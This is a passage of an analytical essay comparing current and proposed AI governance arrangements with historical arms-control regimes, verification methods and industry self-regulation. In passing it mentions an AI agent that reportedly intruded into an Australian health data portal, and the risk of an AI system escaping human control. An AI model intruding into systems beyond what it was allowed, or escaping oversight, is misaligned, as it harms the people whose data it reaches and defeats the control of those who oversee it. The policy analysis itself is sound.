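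Hardware is the easiest part of AI for governments to control. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. Regulators of the largest training runs could concentrate on five to ten companies. By 2030 a single run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide.

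Belfield's proposal assumes that AI progress will keep requiring more computing power. Better algorithms, or ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, would weaken the proposal. Chip production may not stay concentrated among a few suppliers either, because a country that can't import chips has a strong reason to make its own. Some American officials expected their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb to last indefinitely, but it lasted four years. A regime that depends on controlling chips might therefore work well for a while and then become ineffective, even if nobody broke the rules.

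### When military and civilian uses look alike

AI also has far more uses than a nuclear warhead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that two features determine whether states can limit it. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish the military version from the civilian one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An agreement needs more inspection when the difference is harder to see.

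The other feature is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Inspectors at a drone factory may learn much more about a country's other weapons and products than inspectors at a nuclear plant would. The worst case is a widely used technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because states need intrusive inspections but can't risk allowing them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

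They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some of the technologies changed over time. The table shows the number of cases in which states reached any agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | 2 of 2, including long-range missiles after 1970 | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognize | 3 of 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | 1 of 5, including cyber weapons and recent drones |

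The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Three of the sixteen successes for easily recognized, widely used technology were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries.

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so American negotiators wanted inspections as part of a missile freeze. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and looked different. This is a third explanation for why SALT I succeeded after the 1964 freeze had failed, alongside better satellites and a more equal balance of forces.

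Spacecraft became harder to classify over the same period. A vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would need could expose sensitive information.

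Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, since military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin, because it rests on five cases, and in one of them, motor vehicles, no government seems to have tried very hard to agree on limits. They also judged for themselves which technologies had military and civilian uses that were easy to distinguish. And they left out components and means of production, such as microprocessors, so their data don't directly test a limit on AI chips. They warn, however, that most of the technologies they left out would also belong in the dead zone, and that no international agreement limits them.

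They advise regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. States could, for example, ban AI attacks on one another's nuclear command systems, and the victim would have a good chance of noticing a violation. But nobody can respond until the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control.

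### Could anyone check a limit on AI?

The dead zone is a problem only if inspectors have to look inside AI systems, so researchers are looking for methods that reveal less. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) mentions early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing.

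*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining six layers of checks, from security features built into chips to protection for whistleblowers. If the layers fail independently, six checks that each catch 30 percent of violations would together catch 88 percent (1 − 0.7⁶). But if the same trick defeats all six, they catch no more than one would. The report, based partly on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have barely examined many of the practical questions.

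*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It suggests that verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years, by which time its result would hardly matter. Slowing violations is a more realistic aim than catching every one, and it suits AI better than nuclear weapons, because a secretly built bomb is dangerous however long it took to build.

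Someone also has to check compliance, and the Lowy Institute article proposes Australia, which has no leading AI developer to favour and no use for a rival's secrets. It notes that Australia rescued the nuclear test ban in 1996 by taking the text to the UN General Assembly when negotiations deadlocked. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the treaty has a worldwide network of monitoring stations but has never entered into force.

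A recent case shows how sensitive inspections of AI companies would be. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had agreed to this assessment, and a company would presumably guard its methods even more closely from inspectors sent by a rival state. But the arrangement also suggests a compromise, in which inspectors see everything and report only whether the company complied. The INF Treaty's missile sensors worked on a similar principle.

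### Ten doublings in three years

Old arms agreements dealt with weapons that took years to build, but AI changes faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

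If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times during a three-year negotiation, growing by a factor of 1,024. The table compares growth at this pace and at half this pace over two rounds of trade talks described by Cihon and colleagues.

| Length of negotiation | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (19 countries cut tariffs, 1947) | 5 times | 2 times |
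| 36 months | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 91 months (125 parties, from 1986) | 41 million times | 6,400 times |

The figure of 41 million mainly shows that nobody should extend the trend that far. Even extending it three years is questionable. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and a thousandfold increase would mean tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work, which evaluators would struggle to test. A model with a horizon a thousand times longer also isn't necessarily a thousand times more dangerous. The current pace is uncertain too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic put recent progress, on a different measure, at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Still, even at half the speed, models' horizons would be 32 times longer when negotiators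 finished than when they began.

Faster progress also makes cheating more tempting. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret effort had a 20 percent chance of succeeding within one period, and monitoring had to catch 63 percent of unfinished efforts to deter it. If faster progress raises the chance of success to 25 percent, monitoring must catch 87 percent. At 30 percent, even catching every unfinished effort isn't enough to deter cheating.

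Rapid change weakens fixed thresholds most. Governments have often based AI rules on the amount of computation used in training because they can measure it beforehand, whereas they may learn what a model can do only afterward. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Belfield expected that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 2,000 times the threshold, so a rule meant for a few exceptional models could end up covering many ordinary ones. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that at first takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 3 × 10²⁴ five years later, so a developer could reach it while staying far below the threshold. The naval tonnage limits of 1922 became outdated more slowly because a ton of battleship provided much the same fighting power in 1935 as in 1922.

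This favours rules that members can adjust without a new treaty, as in the Montreal Protocol. Cihon and colleagues also suggest regular renegotiation, expiry dates and modules that members can add later. But adjustment has to be quick, since at the current pace the time horizon would grow tenfold between annual meetings. It also requires governments to accept changes they may have voted against, and great powers rarely do so when their security is at stake. Debre and Dijkstra's results give no reason to expect amendment procedures to make an AI organization last longer. The better argument for these procedures is that without them, a rule may stay in force long after it has stopped restraining anyone.

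A treaty could combine permanent rules with adjustable ones. Duties to report large training runs and admit inspectors could be permanent, because they would make sense at any level of AI capability. Numerical thresholds could go in an annex that a technical committee revises every few months by an agreed formula. Members would then argue over the formula once instead of over every new threshold, although a government that disliked the results could still leave.

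Rapid progress might also make an agreement easier to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider plans that would normally have seemed naive. A single shock fades, but AI could produce a series of alarming new abilities that keep governments willing to consider such plans for longer. But the same abilities could also persuade a leading country that it was months from a decisive advantage and should refuse to stop.

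Negotiators can move fast enough if the terms are ready. The Washington conference took twelve weeks from Hughes's opening speech to the signing of the naval treaty, which is less time than one doubling takes at today's pace. But the delegates were limiting ships, which were easy to see and count. Monitoring equipment for data centres would take much longer to develop and test than a crisis is likely to last, so governments would need to start that work before they agreed on any limit.

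## What does the record suggest about the AI arrangements that exist now?

None of the main AI arrangements in late 2026 limits how capable a model may become. Governments and companies have mostly agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to check their own work, while the United States relies on export controls to stay ahead of China. These arrangements therefore resemble past hotlines, industry codes, expert panels and trade embargoes more than the treaties that cut navies and missiles.

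### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two almost identical official statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

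It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hopeful the same day, and expected the dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November a Chinese commentary, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one since.

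The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did produce an understanding about weapons. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

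The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar gaps in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides still have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a government that doesn't report. They also need a common definition of a major risk.

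### Confidence-building is not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they aren't arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. As a confidence-building measure, the channel succeeds if an accident doesn't become a crisis, even if both countries build AI as fast as before.

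The Cold War record of such measures is fairly good. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints in private. By a commonly cited count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. Relations were also improving in those years, so the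 whole drop can't be attributed to the agreement. But the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other cooperation stopped. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives six months' notice.

Other measures failed when governments most needed them. European states agreed in 1975 to announce large military exercises in advance, and later added inspections and a right to ask about unusual troop movements. In February 2022 Ukraine used that right to ask about the Russian army on its border, but Russia didn't answer and then invaded.

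Crisis communication between the United States and China has a worse record than it had between the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders usually treated it as something both sides needed, whereas Chinese leaders have often treated it as a favour they could withdraw. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing. In 2022 the Chinese government cancelled several military dialogues to protest against the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, had no second round under President Joe Biden.

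A simple calculation shows how a channel can help or backfire. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in another, and officials in the second country see a 20 percent chance that the first country's government ordered it. Suppose that government would send a warning after 60 percent of accidents and a false warning after 30 percent of deliberate attacks.

| Share of accidents reported | Chance of a deliberate attack if a warning arrives | Chance if no warning arrives |
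|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 30% |
| 95% | 7% | 78% |

A channel that both sides use regularly is more informative, but its silence is also more alarming. If Beijing or Washington stopped answering during a quarrel over Taiwan, the other side could mistake an ordinary accident for an attack.

The sea agreement is harder to copy for AI because a government can warn its rival about an AI accident only if it has heard from the company responsible. The captains in 1972 were naval officers who reported to the governments that had signed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health data portal in June, and that the government didn't find out until September. If a US ally had to wait three months, a channel to Beijing that promises prompt warnings will need rules requiring companies to report accidents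 to their government.

### Companies that check themselves

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord says companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

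1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

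Two older industry codes suggest what might decide who is right. American chemical companies launched one of them, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside inspection or penalties at the time, so a polluter could join to improve its reputation without polluting less. It later added outside certification, and it still exists.

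Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams visit and grade every American plant. The chief executives of other nuclear companies hear the grades, and a bad one can raise a plant's insurance premium. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with making plants safer. He thinks it worked because one more accident could have shut down the whole industry, and because a government regulator could step in if private pressure failed.

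AI companies are hostages of each other to some extent, since a disaster at one could bring harsh laws for all of them. But most American nuclear plants of the 1980s sold electricity in their own regions and didn't compete for customers. A nuclear company that spent an extra month on repairs lost money but no market share, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose both. The White House accord has outside auditors, which Responsible Care at first lacked, but it has no insurer that charges more after a bad audit and no regulator that reads the audits.

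The companies' earlier promises give more direct evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made from 2023 onwards. The companies averaged a little over half the available points, and 11 of them scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The study counted only what companies disclosed, so some may have taken precautions in private.

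A promise by one company is weaker still when keeping it means falling behind rivals. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Defenders of the decision argue that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones take the lead. Critics reply that a safety promise is of little use if it lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organized in November cites the change as a reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

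Both sides describe the same prisoner's dilemma. A company that promises to pause alone gets the worst outcome in every round, and its rivals lose nothing by continuing.

Pauses in nuclear testing lasted longer when rivals joined them. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about eighteen months. The moratoriums that began in the 1990s, which all five recognized nuclear powers eventually joined, lasted for decades. The end of the Cold War made stopping much easier, so joint restraint wasn't the only difference between the two periods. Still, the comparison suggests judging a pledge to pause AI development by whether it takes effect when competitors accept the same terms.

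### Declarations among governments

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta didn't sign.

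President Emmanuel Macron has tried this format before. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace of 2018 listed nine principles, including protecting elections and not hacking back. About 80 governments and 700 companies eventually supported it, with the United States joining three years late. Remaining a supporter requires little, so the text can stay open for signature indefinitely. Cyberattacks on elections and infrastructure continued, although nobody can measure how many there would have been without the call. The new call has fewer signatories, but one of its promises is specific and can be tested, because outsiders will eventually find out about serious incidents that a signatory kept quiet.

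On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

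Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Britain may have to choose between a text weak enough for Washington to accept and a stronger one with fewer members. The G20's record on expensive promises isn't encouraging. Its leaders agreed in 2009 to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies and repeated the promise for years, but their governments' support for fossil fuels reached a record high in 2022, during an energy crisis.

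### A convention, a panel and two rival networks

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may also join. Its parties must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on this to a conference of the parties. But they don't have to apply it to national security, and they can choose how far to apply its rules directly to private companies. Critics say these exceptions cover most of what worries people about advanced AI. Negotiators accepted them partly to attract the United States and other non-members.

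The same organization's 2001 cybercrime convention is the best guide to how long this one may last. It now has around 80 parties, many of them outside Europe, and police use it to get electronic evidence from abroad. Russia never joined and promoted a rival UN treaty, which dozens of states signed in 2025, but the older convention continues alongside it. This precedent suggests that the AI convention could last, but it is less encouraging about effectiveness, because police forces want each other's evidence, whereas no ministry gains in the same way from reporting on its own use of AI.

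In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel summarizes research on AI but can't tell anyone what to do. The United States opposed it. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. It has survived bitter disputes over climate policy for 38 years, partly because governments approve its summaries line by line and so have a stake in them. But each full assessment takes five to seven years, which is too slow to be useful for AI. Bodies created by existing organizations also end more often than those founded directly by states, so the IPCC's survival is weak evidence that the AI panel will last.

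National AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with ten founding members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. They test models together and compare methods. This is close to a coordination problem, since every institute gains from results that the others can read. The network has lasted, but its purpose has shifted. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and in December the network adopted a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. By Krasner's test, a retreat from preventing harm to measuring performance would come close to changing the regime itself.

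China belongs to the UN bodies but wasn't a founding member of the institutes' network. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, presenting it as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Some Western observers see it as an attempt to build a Chinese-led bloc. Chinese officials answer that existing groups leave out most of the world, and the network's membership partly supports this.

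The Chinese government led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016 over American objections and now has more than 100 members. It lends alongside the World Bank and hasn't replaced it. An AI organization could last in the same way, since overlap with older bodies doesn't seem to shorten the lives of international organizations. But the bank gives its members loans, and the Shanghai body could more easily become a zombie if it offers only meetings and declarations. Cheap computing power or free models would give poorer members a reason to keep it active.

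### Chip controls and threats of sabotage

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In mid-November 2026, a few days before Trump met Xi, it tightened the rules again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best Chinese buyers could get with a licence. He added that they had ordered few while building their own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

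The Western allies ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994, through a small office in Paris called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had no treaty, and members often quarrelled over sales. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom lasted anyway because its members feared the Soviet Union more than they minded losing the trade, and it closed soon after that fear was gone.

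Two differences make the comparison with CoCom less reassuring for supporters of chip controls. The Soviet Union was never a major customer, whereas China is the world's largest chip market. CoCom's exceptions also needed its members' agreement, but the White House can change American rules alone, as Trump did in December 2025 when he allowed sales of the H200 to China. American controls will probably last in some form, though what they restrict will probably change several times.

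Some analysts worry that the new controls will wreck the dialogue. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that they see the controls as a test of the two countries' détente, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Bessent insists that competition won't affect the understanding on military AI. He has some precedent, since the United States signed SALT I and the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 while CoCom's export controls were in full operation. But Soviet leaders had lived with those controls for two decades by then, and nobody tightened them in the week of the summit.

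Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of order in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that gave it lasting dominance. The threatened power could steal the project's secrets, quietly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centres with malware and finally bomb them. Knowing this should deter each side from trying for dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". To keep it stable, they suggest building data centres away from cities, making the steps of escalation clear, and letting the sides see more of each other's projects.

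One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Suppose officials think a rival's project has a probability q of producing dominance, which would do their country 100 units of harm. An attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, and the expected harm from retaliation is 10 units. Attacking makes sense if 0.5 × q × 100 is more than 10, which means q must be above 20 percent. An ordinary project at 5 percent should be safe. But officials have to estimate q from satellite pictures and stolen documents. If they wrongly put the ordinary project at 25 percent, they start an unnecessary conflict, and if they put a dangerous project at 10 percent, they let it finish. Nuclear deterrence needs much less judgement, because a missile attack is easier to identify than a dangerous project.

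Supporters can reply that the threat doesn't have to be precise. Rivals already spy on and hack each other, the largest data centres can't be hidden, and even a moderate risk of sabotage might persuade a government to reassure its rival before a final push for dominance. That argument holds only if dominance requires a few huge, visible sites and sabotage would do lasting damage, but a company could have copies of its software elsewhere.

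Past attempts to stop weapons programmes by force resemble this proposal more closely than the nuclear standoff does. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its programme in secret. Around 2010 a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. States have been willing to attack much weaker countries, though the attacks usually only delayed the programmes. The United States did not attack China even before it had a bomb, and both countries would have more reason to hold back now.

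### Which will last, and which will matter?

| Arrangement | Type of problem | Members | Secretariat | Verification | Exit terms | Overlap with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Mostly coordination | Two states | None announced | None | Either side can stop | Military hotlines |
| White House accord | Collaboration | Six companies | None | Auditors and board committees | Non-binding | Paris Call |
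| One company's pause pledge | Collaboration | One company | Its own staff | Mostly its own | The company can rewrite it | Other companies' policies |
| Paris Call | Both | Six states, ten companies | None announced | Testing "where appropriate" | Non-binding | White House accord |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Both | G20 members | None in the G20 | Independent checks, undefined | Not drafted | Paris Call, UN dialogue |
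| UN panel and dialogue | Coordination | 40 experts; all UN members | UN staff | None | The General Assembly can end them | Other expert reports |
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly collaboration | European and other states | Council of Europe staff | Reports by governments | About three months' notice | EU AI Act |
| Network of AI institutes | Coordination | Ten founding members | Small; a member coordinates | Joint test exercises | Members can leave | Standards bodies |
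| World AI Cooperation Organization | Mostly coordination | Chinese-led | Planned in Shanghai | None announced | Depends on its charter | UN bodies, the institutes' network |
| Chip export controls | Competitive | United States and some allies | National licensing offices | Licences and investigations | Each government can change its rules | China's own controls |
| Deterrence by sabotage (proposed) | Competitive | United States and China | None | Each side's spies | None | The incident channel |

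The next table rates how likely each arrangement is to exist in some form in ten years and, separately, how likely it is to change what developers or governments do. The ratings are rough judgements based on the precedents, and the last column gives the main reason to distrust each rating.

| Arrangement | Closest historical class | Likely to persist? | Likely to change behaviour? | Main weakness of the comparison |
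|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Cold War confidence-building measures | Yes, with interruptions | In some crises | China has often suspended such contacts |
| White House accord | Industry codes | Perhaps, under another name | A little, unless insurers or regulators use the audits | The firms compete much harder |
| One company's pause pledge | Unilateral test moratoriums | No | Only while it is cheap | Few cases, all of them states |
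| Paris Call | The 2018 cyber call | Yes, on paper | A little, through incident alerts | One precedent, with an unmeasured effect |
| Manchester Compact | G20 commitments | The G20, yes; the compact may never exist | A little | No text yet |
| UN panel and dialogue | Climate panel, other UN offshoots | Probably | Indirectly, through shared facts | The best-known case is a survivor |
| Council of Europe convention | The cybercrime convention | Yes | In public services more than in AI companies | Police had stronger reasons to cooperate |
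| Network of AI institutes | Technical bodies | Probably | Yes, on how institutes test models | Testing has military value |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese-led development bank | Yes, if states found it formally | Mostly through aid | It may have no money to lend |
| Chip export controls | CoCom | Yes, with changing contents | Yes, already | China is a far larger market |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Attacks on nuclear programmes | As an implicit threat | Possibly, in either direction | No case between equals |

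Most of the arrangements that look durable require little of their members, as Downs and colleagues would predict. Export controls are the main exception. They impose real costs and have lasted four years, but the country that bears most of the cost never agreed to them, so it can't leave, however much it resents them.

The ratings for the US–China channel could change soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce runs out less than a month later. If the truce collapses and officials keep answering each other's alerts, the channel will have kept working through a dispute, which earlier links between the two militaries failed to do.
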